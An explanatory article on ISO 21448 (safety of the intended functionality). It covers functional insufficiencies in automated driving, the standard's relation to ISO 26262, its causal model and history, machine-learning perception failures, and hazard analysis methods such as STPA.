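# ISO 21448: safety of the intended functionality and the limits of machine perception in driving

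## Hazards without faults: basic terms and the causal model

ISO 21448 is the international standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which engineers shorten to SOTIF. In its definitions, ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system, which brakes by itself when it predicts a collision. On a highway, the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The camera and brakes work and the software runs as written, but the braking is dangerous because the driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

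ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in what the designers specified or a limit on what the technology can do. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm means injury to people. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that this excludes property damage. Risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. The definition therefore allows systems that sometimes err, provided the developer can argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre.

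### The contrast with ISO 26262

Since 2011 the car industry has had a safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262. It deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The second edition (ISO, 2018) lists two sources of such risk: random hardware failures, and systematic failures, which stem from mistakes in design or production. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) gives a flipped bit in a memory cell and a software deadlock as typical faults.

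Engineers use ISO 26262 to look for faults that could make a vehicle depart from its intended function, which they assume is safe. They use ISO 21448 to check whether that function, and the technology that carries it out, is safe. For a braking system, an ISO 26262 analysis covers what happens if the camera freezes or a controller demands the wrong brake pressure, but not how often a working camera and working software will mistake a sign for a truck. A sentence in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 explicitly excluded such errors as part of the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. The 2018 edition dropped that sentence, as a marked-up comparison from ISO (2018) shows, but its scope is still malfunctioning behaviour. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 21448 keeps the older definitions of risk and safety and adds incomplete requirements and technical limitations,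 which are generally outside the scope of ISO 26262.

The line between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, which is a natural reading because a poor specification is a design error. The standards treat insufficiencies and faults separately because they need different measures. For example, a redundant, identical processor will expose a flipped bit because the two results disagree, but it will not expose a misread sign because both copies of the detector make the same mistake.

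Engineers can also grade the same function differently under the two standards. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation) and controllability (how readily the people involved can avoid the harm). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D or, for the mildest combinations, require only ordinary quality management. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analyzed a hands-off driving assistant that wrongly classifies the road as suitable and invites the driver to let go of the wheel. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigned no integrity level because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injury and that a driver could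 normally, though not always, control, which was enough to require a closer look at the risk. The first screening under ISO 21448 is stricter because it rules out a hazard only if people can generally control it or it does no harm, however rarely the situation occurs, according to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

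Test drives suggest that insufficiencies are more common than faults. Fu and colleagues sorted more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. A disengagement is an occasion on which automated driving ended during a test. Insufficiencies accounted for five times as many as faults. The companies' own reports varied greatly in detail, and a disengagement is not a crash, so the ratio is a better guide to where engineers have work to do than to how dangerous each cause is. The researchers also watched about ten hours of public road-test videos and found 71 scenes in which the system made a visible error in perceiving its surroundings or choosing its next move. They judged that 62 of these scenes could have led to a collision or another hazardous situation if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently.

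### From triggering condition to harm

ISO describes the path to an injury as a chain, and the road sign example can illustrate each link. The chain starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the system's wrong reaction. A scenario is a sequence of traffic scenes over time, with the actions and events that link them. In the example, the triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position on a bend together with a low sun. Several conditions may have to accumulate before the system reacts wrongly.

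The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, in this example the detector's limited accuracy. The insufficiency has existed since the system was designed and may have had no effect for years. Once active, it produces an output insufficiency, which means that one element of the system, such as the detector, passes on a wrong result. Fu and colleagues distinguish sixteen types of output insufficiency, including missed objects, ghost objects, wrong classifications and wrong predictions of where a road user will go. When the detector labels the sign as a vehicle, the result is a false positive, a report of an object that is not there. Missing a real vehicle would be a false negative.

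If nothing later in the system corrects the error, the result is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, in this case hard braking for no reason. That behaviour causes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. Betschinske and colleagues take two hazards of unintended braking from the standard, a rear-end collision and a fall by someone inside the vehicle. A hazardous event occurs when the hazard coincides with a scenario in which it can hurt someone, such as another car following closely. Harm follows if the people involved cannot control the event, but the driver behind may still prevent it by braking or swerving in time.

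Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a triggering condition at the start of this chain has to reach the system through its inputs, whereas a condition at the end that turns bad behaviour into injury need not. Road friction, for example, does not show in a camera image but can determine whether a car stops in time. An obstacle in the lane is both kinds of condition, since the detector misses it and the car hits it. The distinction between the two lets engineers judge how severe a sudden stop would be before they look for what might cause one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also find that the standard's model treats time too coarsely. Missing an obstacle in a single camera frame does no damage if the car brakes a little harder a moment later, but a run of misses on the approach can end in a crash.

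Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency depend on it. Defining the term by its causes or effects would make these definitions circular. They propose starting from harm, defining a hazard simply as a potential source of harm, and calling behaviour hazardous if it can lead to a hazard. This changes little in everyday use, but assigning probabilities to the links in the causal model requires knowing exactly where each one begins.

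The system's architecture determines how many elements must err to cause hazardous behaviour. An insufficiency is single-point if, once triggered, it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. If the braking system relies on its camera alone, misreading the sign as a vehicle is a single-point insufficiency. If the system also requires radar confirmation, the same misreading becomes multiple-point, because the car brakes for the sign only when the radar errs too. However, the car then fails to brake for a real vehicle if either sensor misses it.

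Combining different designs helps only where their weaknesses differ. Fu and colleagues ran three driving programs, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same simulated traffic and counted 42 output insufficiencies, spread very unevenly among the three. Apollo was the most capable, but in one run it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto detected the cyclist earlier. The experiment shows that the programs have different weaknesses, but because none of them was steering the simulated car, it does not show whether a system could switch between them in time.

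Misuse can contribute to harm at two points in the causal chain. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver turns on a highway function in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the behaviour harder to control or its result more severe; ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep while supervising the system and a passenger who unbuckles. A driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect foreseeable inattention also has a functional insufficiency, even though it does not control the brakes or steering.

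### Two kinds of insufficiency

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control whose designers did not fully specify the headway (the distance to keep from the vehicle in front), so the car follows too closely. Another is an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. The system cannot handle the sign properly, even though it has violated no requirement.

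A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way. ISO lists limited sensor range, limited computing performance and limited actuation. Fu and colleagues encountered the computing limit in their simulations, where the system could drop a video frame and miss one or more objects when the graphics processor was short of computing power. Mistaking the sign for a vehicle is another example, since the designers surely wanted the detector to tell the two apart and it could not do so reliably enough.

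Performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification can be hard to tell apart. ISO counts a sensor's limited range as a performance insufficiency, while Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a detection range poorly chosen for the intended roads as an example of an insufficiency of specification. The car detects too little in both cases, but the repair begins with the requirements if the designers specified too little range, and with the sensor if it provides less than they needed.

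### Sense, plan and act, and the division of work with the driver

The standard divides a driving system into three parts. The sense part builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras, radar and other sensors, the plan part chooses a manoeuvre, and the act part carries it out through brakes, steering and drive. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which studies a program that plans a car's path, locates insufficiencies either in one of these parts or in the system as a whole. Putze and colleagues describe insufficiencies in two of the parts, using the example of an automated car following a truck with plates of ice on it. The sensors have only a limited view of the truck's load, so the car does not increase its distance. This limit is a performance insufficiency in sensing, and the hazardous behaviour it causes is inaction. If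 the ice then falls, the car may carry out an evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified badly, which is an insufficiency of specification in planning.

The level of driving automation determines who can rescue such a situation. ISO takes the levels from SAE J3016, a widely used classification. In the table, "fallback" means taking over the driving, or bringing the car to a state of minimal risk, after a failure or a detected insufficiency.

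| Level | Tasks of the system | Tasks of the person | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | No regular part of the driving | All of the driving | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | A share of steering and speed control | The rest of that control, watching the road and responding, fallback | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | Steering and speed control | Watching the road and responding, fallback | Limited |
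| 3, conditional automation | Steering and speed control, watching the road and responding | Fallback, for which the user must stay ready | Limited |
| 4, high automation | All of these tasks, including fallback | None | Limited |
| 5, full automation | All of these tasks, including fallback | None | Unlimited |

ISO 21448 applies to Levels 1 to 5 and to emergency intervention systems such as AEB. The important change is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times and respond to any obstacle the system misses. From Level 3, the system monitors the road while it is engaged. Putze and colleagues object that the standard's definition of controllability, taken from ISO 26262, does not reflect this change because it relies on people reacting in time. They would extend the definition to include the system's own ability to avert harm.

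The last column refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is specified to work, such as road type, weather, time of day and speed. A narrow domain excludes many triggering conditions, but only if the system can tell when it has left the domain. Abbaspour's hands-off assistant failed to do this. Fu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a system misjudges the weather and keeps relying on its camera when the light is too poor for it. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 explicitly extends the search for hazards beyond the domain.

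### How a learned detector fails without a coding error

Much of the sensing in current systems relies on machine learning, and ISO states that poor perception, lack of robustness and unexpected decisions are particularly relevant to functions that use it. Systems usually process images with a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over the grid of numbers that makes up an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of texture, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. The network then outputs a position, label and score for each object, for example "vehicle, 0.9" for the label and score, and the program treats the object as real if its score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

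No programmer writes down what a vehicle looks like. The developers collect images, label the objects in them, and let a training procedure adjust the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its answers match the labels as well as possible. In symbols, for n images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, training looks for weights w that make the average error

(1/n) · Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where f_w(x) is the network's answer for an image x and L measures how far that answer is from the label. The sum runs over the training images and nothing else. A kind of scene that appears twice in a million images barely affects it, and one that never appears does not affect it at all. Faced with such a scene on the road, the network still computes an answer, by the same multiplications and additions as ever, and may attach a high score to it. A review of the code would find nothing wrong, for every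 line does what it should.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists failure to detect objects in unseen conditions as a hazard that can lead to a fatal collision. Machine learning also blurs the distinction between insufficient specification and insufficient performance, because training images partly replace a written specification. If a detector misses an overturned lorry and no training image showed one, an engineer could blame the data for defining vehicles incompletely, or the network for generalising poorly from it.

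### What the standard leaves out

ISO 21448 excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262 and the cybersecurity threats covered by ISO/SAE 21434. For learned perception, the second exclusion means that the same weakness can fall under either ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434. A sticker that makes a network misread a sign is a triggering condition if the effect is accidental, but a security matter if an attacker designed the sticker for that purpose. The 2026 risk assessment of neural networks treats such crafted inputs as a hazard alongside unfamiliar conditions, and a developer has to deal with both, whichever standard applies.

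Deliberate abuse is also out of scope. ISO uses the term for actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and it excludes deliberate alterations to the system and use with intent to harm from its definition of misuse. The standard therefore covers the driver who dozes off at Level 2 but not one who modifies the car to defeat its monitoring. It also does not apply to hazards that come directly from a technology, such as eye damage from a lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), and it is not meant for established functions such as airbags and stability control, for which the industry already has trusted test methods. It does cover remote operation of a vehicle, and back-office messages that can affect the vehicle's decisions, when they can create a safety hazard.

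## What the documents show: from the 2019 specification to the draft second edition

ISO published ISO 26262 in November 2011. The following year, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, explained in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* why the standard did not fit driver assistance. They argued that a system that interprets traffic will sometimes misjudge it, however good sensors and computers become. The consequences can be as serious as those of a hardware failure.

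Their argument starts from the way engineers work under ISO 26262. A team writes a safety goal, refines it into requirements for the system and then for the software, and then writes the code, checking at each step that the more detailed description agrees with the one above it. But each refinement relies on a simplified model of the world. For an emergency brake, the goal "no unintended braking" might become "brake only for an obstacle", and later "an obstacle is a certain pattern of radar reflections". If a drinks can produces the same pattern, the car can brake for it even though every check succeeded.

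The problem predates cameras and radar. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a 2009 case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in which a pothole set off an airbag and led to an accident. The designers had defined a crash by its acceleration, and the pothole produced the same one. Such ambiguous cases are rare enough to tolerate in an airbag, but an emergency brake faces many more of them. From physics alone, a braking system can establish that a collision is unavoidable no more than a few hundred milliseconds before impact. To be useful, it has to act earlier, on assumptions about reaction times, tyres and the behaviour of other drivers, and some of those assumptions will fail.

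With machine learning, engineers have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of labelled driving, and a general-purpose program that adapts to them, but no complete model to check against. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that testing every neuron of an untrained network proves only that "neurons behave like neurons". The safety goal never becomes a requirement that a software test could verify.

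Spanfelner and colleagues proposed accepting that some risk would remain and measuring it. A developer would identify the conditions that disturb a sensor, test combinations of them, estimate how often the whole system violates its safety goal, and compare the result with an accepted rate. ISO 26262 already used failure rates this way for random hardware failures, and they wanted its second edition to cover insufficiencies too. They argued that if the standard excluded insufficiencies, it would also have to exclude airbags and stability control, and would then be largely useless.

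### The decision to write a separate document

*Development of the ISO 21448* (Schnellbach and Griessnig, 2019) reports that ISO's working group on functional safety, which is responsible for both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, had decided "years ago" to close the gap. The group chose to do this in a separate standard rather than in ISO 26262. It had a working draft numbered 21448 by 24 February 2017, well before the second edition of ISO 26262 came out in 2018.

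The trade press offers several accounts of the split. Automotive IQ's *SOTIF*, an undated article, traces the work to a subgroup within the revision of ISO 26262. McLellan (2018), in *History of ISO 26262*, writes that the committee moved one part of what might have been in ISO 26262 into another standard. Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, reports that the vote for a separate standard was close and that sceptics questioned the need for one. McLellan and Yoshida both relied on Kurt Shuler, a marketing executive at the chip-design company Arteris who worked on the second edition, so their accounts are not independent.

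Another undated article, Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, says that SOTIF was meant to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, but that its scope and complexity delayed the revision of that standard until the committee submitted SOTIF separately. It is credible that SOTIF began as part of the revision, since several accounts agree on this. However, only this article gives the number 14, and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 ends at Part 12.

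In April 2018, two engineers at the design-software company Mentor wrote in Tech Design Forums' *ISO 26262* (2018) that the coming document would give guidelines only for Levels 0 to 2. They added that experts were struggling to define how to make a system safe even at those levels. In March 2019, Riccardo Mariani, Intel's chief functional safety technologist, told Yoshida that ISO 26262 was not enough, pointing to an accident involving an Uber vehicle and other cases of automated driving systems misbehaving.

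### From specification to standard

The first published version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). ISO uses a PAS when an industry needs guidance quickly, because the experts in a working group can agree on it without the full round of national ballots that an International Standard requires. But a PAS has a limited life, after which ISO must turn it into another type of document or withdraw it.

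ISO took about three and a half years to convert the PAS into a full standard. National standards bodies voted on a 169-page ISO draft (2021) between January and April 2021. Chaussis (2021), a safety expert at Renault, told a conference that companies could already use the draft. He expected the final standard in the first quarter of 2022, and it appeared in June. ISO then withdrew the PAS.

| | PAS, January 2019 | Standard, June 2022 |
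|---|---|---|
| Length | 54 pages | 181 pages |
| Systems covered | Mainly emergency intervention and Levels 1 and 2; higher levels might need additional measures | Emergency intervention and Levels 1 to 5 |
| Defined terms | 18 | 34 |
| What starts the hazardous reaction | A triggering event | A triggering condition |
| Place of misuse | Beside functional insufficiencies in the definition of SOTIF | Inside the causal model, as direct or indirect misuse |
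| Last step of the hazard clause | Specify a validation target | Specify acceptance criteria for the residual risk |
| Phases with safety activities | Design, verification, validation | The same, plus operation |
| Place of machine learning | The introduction and an annex on off-line training | The introduction, the overview of related standards and an annex section |

The 2019 text used the term "functional insufficiencies" in its definition of SOTIF but did not define it. It defined only a "performance limitation", an insufficiency in how developers had implemented a function. It did not clearly cover a function that developers had implemented exactly as specified when the specification itself was inadequate. The 2022 text closed this gap by adding insufficiencies of specification.

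The earlier document also inherited wording that contradicted its purpose. It covered hazards that arise without malfunctions, but one of its notes described a hazardous event as a hazard "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" in a particular situation. In 2022, ISO took the definition of hazard from ISO 26262 and replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", the term that Putze and colleagues found undefined.

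Both versions use the example of a braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, but they explain its causes differently. In 2019, ISO gave the whole episode, from the misreading to the braking, as an example of a triggering event. In 2022, it separated the triggering condition from the performance insufficiency. An engineer needs this separation to decide what to change, because restricting where the system operates can remove the condition, while a better detector reduces the insufficiency. "Condition" is also a better word than "event" for causes that last or build up, such as a low sun on a wet road, because ISO defines an event as something that occurs at a point in time.

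The treatment of misuse changed for a similar reason. The 2019 definition of SOTIF listed foreseeable misuse as a separate source of hazards, whereas the 2022 model shows where each kind of misuse contributes to the chain of events.

Extending the scope to Level 5 was a large step, because the 2019 methods were mainly for systems with a driver who could catch their mistakes. An annex to the 2019 document, for example, worked out an acceptable false alarm rate for emergency braking, a typical driver assistance problem. At Level 4, a missed pedestrian matters as much as a false alarm, and no one is responsible for noticing either.

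Clause 13, on the operation phase, is new. It lists topics to observe after the function reaches its users and describes a process for evaluating and resolving the safety issues that emerge. The activities in the 2019 specification ended with criteria for release. Spanfelner and colleagues had already asked for field monitoring, since tests before release cannot include every situation.

In the 2019 specification, only the objectives at the head of each clause were requirements, and everything else was information. A company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had met them, so two companies could both claim compliance after doing very different amounts of testing. The 2022 standard still describes itself as an argument framework and guidance, but its clauses now also list the work products, such as documents and test results, that a team should have at the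 end of each stage.

### The second edition

The same working group has started a revision. The German standards body DIN, in *Road vehicles*, dates the project's start to 14 October 2025. ISO lists the revision as edition 2, which will replace the 2022 standard, and opened a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. Experts can still change any part of the text at this early stage.

ISO's public entry for the project states no aims for the revision. The scope is the same as in 2022, including the exclusions of faults, cybersecurity and deliberate abuse. This suggests that the committee does not plan to change the boundary with ISO 26262, but it shows little about the clauses and annexes, where new material on machine learning would go. The draft is still under study, so companies continue to apply the 2022 text.

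### Why machine learning came under this standard

The introduction to the 2019 specification already mentioned machine learning once, in an example about functions that fail to comprehend a situation. In 2022, ISO also linked machine learning to lack of robustness and unexpected decisions.

A table in the 2022 introduction also assigns causes of hazardous events to standards. It has a separate row for functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence, which lists only ISO 21448. The 2019 version of the table lacked this row. ISO 26262 still covers faults in these algorithms.

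The practical advice has a weaker status than the assignment. The 2019 document had a short annex titled "Implications for off-line training", meaning training that developers finish before installing the network in a car. Its successor is a section of Annex D, "Implications for Machine Learning" (Simkin, 2023, *AI and Functional Safety*). Both annexes are informative, so a company can comply without following them.

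The introduction connects machine learning with SOTIF without giving reasons, but earlier analyses of ISO 26262 do give them. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) identified five areas of that standard where a learned component would need different treatment from ordinary software: the kinds of hazard, the kinds of fault, the use of training sets, the extent of learning within a system, and the required programming techniques.

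The training set is the deepest problem. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component fully and then verify it against the specification. A training set breaks that assumption because it is always incomplete. A better specification may not help, because nobody can state complete rules for what counts as a pedestrian, and people learn such categories partly from examples. Salay and colleagues suggested using partial rules where they exist. For instance, if a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the software can reject anything taller as a false positive. Such a rule removes some errors but cannot establish that the detector recognises every pedestrian.

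The programming rules also fit learned components badly. The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual software units. Salay and colleagues judged that about 40 percent of those 34 did not apply to learned components. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes makes code easier to check but has no counterpart in a network's weights. Other techniques still apply. Testers can try boundary values without knowing how a component works inside, and they can inject faults into a network by breaking its connections or changing its weights at random. The count measures only whether a technique can be applied, not how much safety it would add.

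Retraining also causes difficulty because the same data can produce a network with a different internal structure on a second training run, so an engineer cannot simply reuse the earlier safety assessment. For this reason, Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. They wanted learned parts placed inside a conventional architecture whose other parts could contain errors made by the learned ones, for example by restricting the learned parts to manoeuvres known to be safe.

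These findings do not by themselves show that machine learning belongs under ISO 21448. Salay and colleagues wanted to repair ISO 26262, and they argued that a flawed training set or learning algorithm was a fault for which engineers could develop special tools. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software requirements of ISO 26262 one by one and added new ones to fill gaps. Spanfelner and colleagues had also wanted a solution within ISO 26262.

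Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data could make a learned detector's error rate low enough for the most critical functions. ISO 21448 has the advantage of allowing such errors if the developer limits their effects and can justify the remaining risk. The same approach works for a radar that cannot measure height, which is why one document covers both learned software and imperfect sensors.

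### The companion documents on AI and automated driving

ISO 21448 treats a learned component mainly through its effects on the vehicle. ISO has since published two further documents that give developers guidance on the component itself. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in 2024. While it was still a draft, Simkin described its scope as undesired behaviour caused by errors in a trained model or AI system, whether those errors come from functional insufficiencies, systematic faults or random hardware faults. For AI components, ISO/PAS 8800 thus brings together causes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 handle separately. It also defines safety properties of AI that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains.

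This arrangement suits the way learned systems fail. When a detector misses a cyclist, the cause could be a gap in the training data, a mistake in the labelling software or a damaged memory cell, and investigators will not know in advance which standard applies. ISO/PAS 8800 adds component-level detail, while ISO 21448 still provides the causal model that links the missed cyclist to the car's behaviour.

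ISO/TS 5083, which followed in 2025, covers the whole vehicle. It is a Technical Specification (TS), another type of ISO document below a full International Standard. According to Simkin's account of the draft, it sets out how to develop and validate a vehicle with an automated driving system, mainly at Levels 3 and 4. It begins with top-level safety goals, has an annex on AI and, unlike ISO 21448, includes cybersecurity at every step.

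ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 both took longer than planned. In March 2023, Simkin expected the first by the end of that year and the second by March 2024. The delays left developers with the informative annex of ISO 21448 as the main car-specific ISO guidance on machine learning, when production vehicles were already using learned perception.

### Voluntary standard and legal duty

ISO standards are voluntary, and the foreword to ISO 21448 refers readers to an explanation of this. *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, presents the standard as a set of industry best practices. A carmaker can make it binding on a supplier by contract, but only legislation or a regulator can impose a legal duty to follow it.

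Type approval creates such a duty. In the European Union and other places that use this system, a manufacturer may not sell a new model until an authority has approved it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate "operational safety" as well as functional safety. The regulation's definition of operational safety closely resembles SOTIF and covers hazards that arise without a system fault, such as missed detections, the effects of fog or sunlight, and foreseeable misuse. The assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of ISO 21448. The manufacturer must still satisfy the regulation, and a claim of compliance with ISO 21448 does not replace the authority's approval.

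EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies the same approach to fully automated vehicles. UN negotiators have also built their draft global regulation on automated driving around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer must present to the authority. China published its national version of ISO 21448, GB/T 43267, in 2023. The "GB/T" prefix means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory.

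A voluntary standard can still matter in court. Spanfelner and colleagues warned in 2012 that if every company handled insufficiencies in its own way, none could rely on its method in a liability case, and buyers could not compare products. With a common standard, both sides can argue from the same description of accepted practice, though a court can find a particular system unsafe regardless.

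## Evidence from analysis: scenario areas and the search for triggering conditions

Engineers can find many of a system's weaknesses through analysis before test driving begins. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until their remaining risk is acceptable. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, where the team can address it, but does not itself make the car safer. A modification that lets the car cope with the scenario, or keeps the car out of it, then moves the scenario to area 1. The search also finds many harmless scenarios, which move from area 4 to area 1.

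In the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, based on research at Bosch, Adee (2023) points out that any change to the system or its surroundings can create new unknown hazardous scenarios. Electric scooters, for example, were not part of road traffic a decade earlier. Adee also shows that a scenario can be unknown even when the team has already thought of the conditions involved. The team may have listed a condition without knowing how the system will respond to it, or may know two conditions, such as dense traffic and occlusion (one object hiding another), but not their combined effect.

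The areas are conceptual. Diagrams show them as rectangles that shrink as work proceeds, but nobody can measure the size of area 3 because its scenarios are unknown. Area 2 has no natural size either, because an engineer can count "low sun" as one scenario or as a thousand, one for each combination of angle, speed and road surface. The goals therefore concern probability. Yang, Di and colleagues report in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas* that the draft standard's goal is to reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour in areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low.

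### One pass through the clauses

Clauses 5 to 12 of the standard form a loop. An imaginary Level 2 highway assistant can illustrate this. It uses a camera and a radar to keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the traffic ahead.

Under Clause 5, the team specifies what the assistant should do, which sensors it uses, where it may operate and what the driver must do. Teams often make assumptions at this stage without noticing. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala says that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen on freeways and highways.

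Under Clause 6, the team identifies which vehicle behaviours could lead to harm, whatever their cause. For the assistant, these include drifting out of the lane, failing to brake and braking for no reason. The team may exclude a behaviour from the analysis only if each of its hazards is either generally controllable or harmless. Betschinske and colleagues therefore keep unintended braking, because the rear-end collision it could cause is neither. The team then sets an acceptance criterion, usually numerical, for the remaining risk.

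Clause 7 covers causes. Suppose a car is driving towards a low sun. Its camera receives so much light that the lane markings disappear from the image, and the detector mistakes a bright seam in the asphalt for the edge of the lane. The low sun is the triggering condition, perhaps together with the seam. The insufficiencies are the camera's limited range of brightness and the detector's limited accuracy. If the car could then steer out of its lane, the team is unlikely to accept the system's response.

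It then needs a modification under Clause 8. Adee lists the standard's options, which include:

- improving the system, for instance with a different type of sensor, a better recognition algorithm or software that detects a blocked sensor;
- restricting the function, by narrowing its operational design domain, limiting its steering force or switching it off at certain times of day;
- handing control back to the driver.

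Each option changes the specification, so the team returns to Clause 5 and repeats the analysis, this time checking whether the remedy creates a new hazard. For example, if the assistant hands over control because the sun blinds its camera, the sun may also be dazzling the driver.

Once the team expects to reach an acceptable risk without further changes, it plans its tests under Clause 9 and justifies the choice of methods. Clause 10 covers known scenarios, so the team tests the assistant in low sun, checking sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the whole system. Under Clause 11, it looks for unknown scenarios by driving long distances in ordinary traffic, feeding the system randomised inputs and trying unusual cases. Under Clause 12, it reviews all the evidence and recommends for or against release. After release, the team continues the search through field monitoring under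 Clause 13.

Tests under Clause 11 can reveal new triggering conditions, but Adee finds that the standard does not explain how to feed them back into the safety analyses, which companies usually produce once, from expert knowledge, and do not update.

### Working backwards from a hazard

ISO suggests a list of methods for Clause 7. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* selects ten of them for its path planner, including analysis of requirements, boundary values, interfaces and lessons from the field. An analysis can run forwards, from a known condition such as rain to its effects on the vehicle, or backwards, from a hazard to the conditions that might cause it. Only backward analysis helps much in finding conditions that nobody has listed yet.

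System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), introduced by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, works backwards from hazards to their causes. It treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that would be unsafe. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a Level 4 car in a joint project with Volkswagen and added a fifth step, the last in the table, to the usual four.

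| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the losses and hazards | Loss: death or injury. Hazard: the car comes too close to a pedestrian |
| Model the control structure | The car's sensors, controllers and actuators, with the commands and feedback between them |
| Find unsafe control actions | 14, of which the team analysed 12 |
| Describe loss scenarios | 103, of which 55 concerned SOTIF |
| Describe triggering conditions | 18 |

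They first listed two ways the car could come too close to a person. It could fail to stop for someone in its lane, or steer out of its lane towards someone nearby. For each command in the control structure, they then asked what would happen if a controller did not give it, gave it wrongly, gave it too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. One unsafe control action was the motion controller giving no brake command. They set aside two others that involved errors by a remote human operator.

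A loss scenario explains why a controller would act unsafely. For example, the motion controller might give no brake command because the car misjudges its own motion. The team removed 48 of the 103 scenarios, mainly because their causes were broken control units or communication faults, which ISO 26262 covers. For the other 55, they looked for triggering conditions in the car's surroundings. In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a person because its perception system supplies wrong information. A possible triggering condition is a low sun, which leads to the wrong information because the sensor technology does not tolerate glare well enough. This weakness is the insufficiency that connects the condition to the scenario. Some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions.

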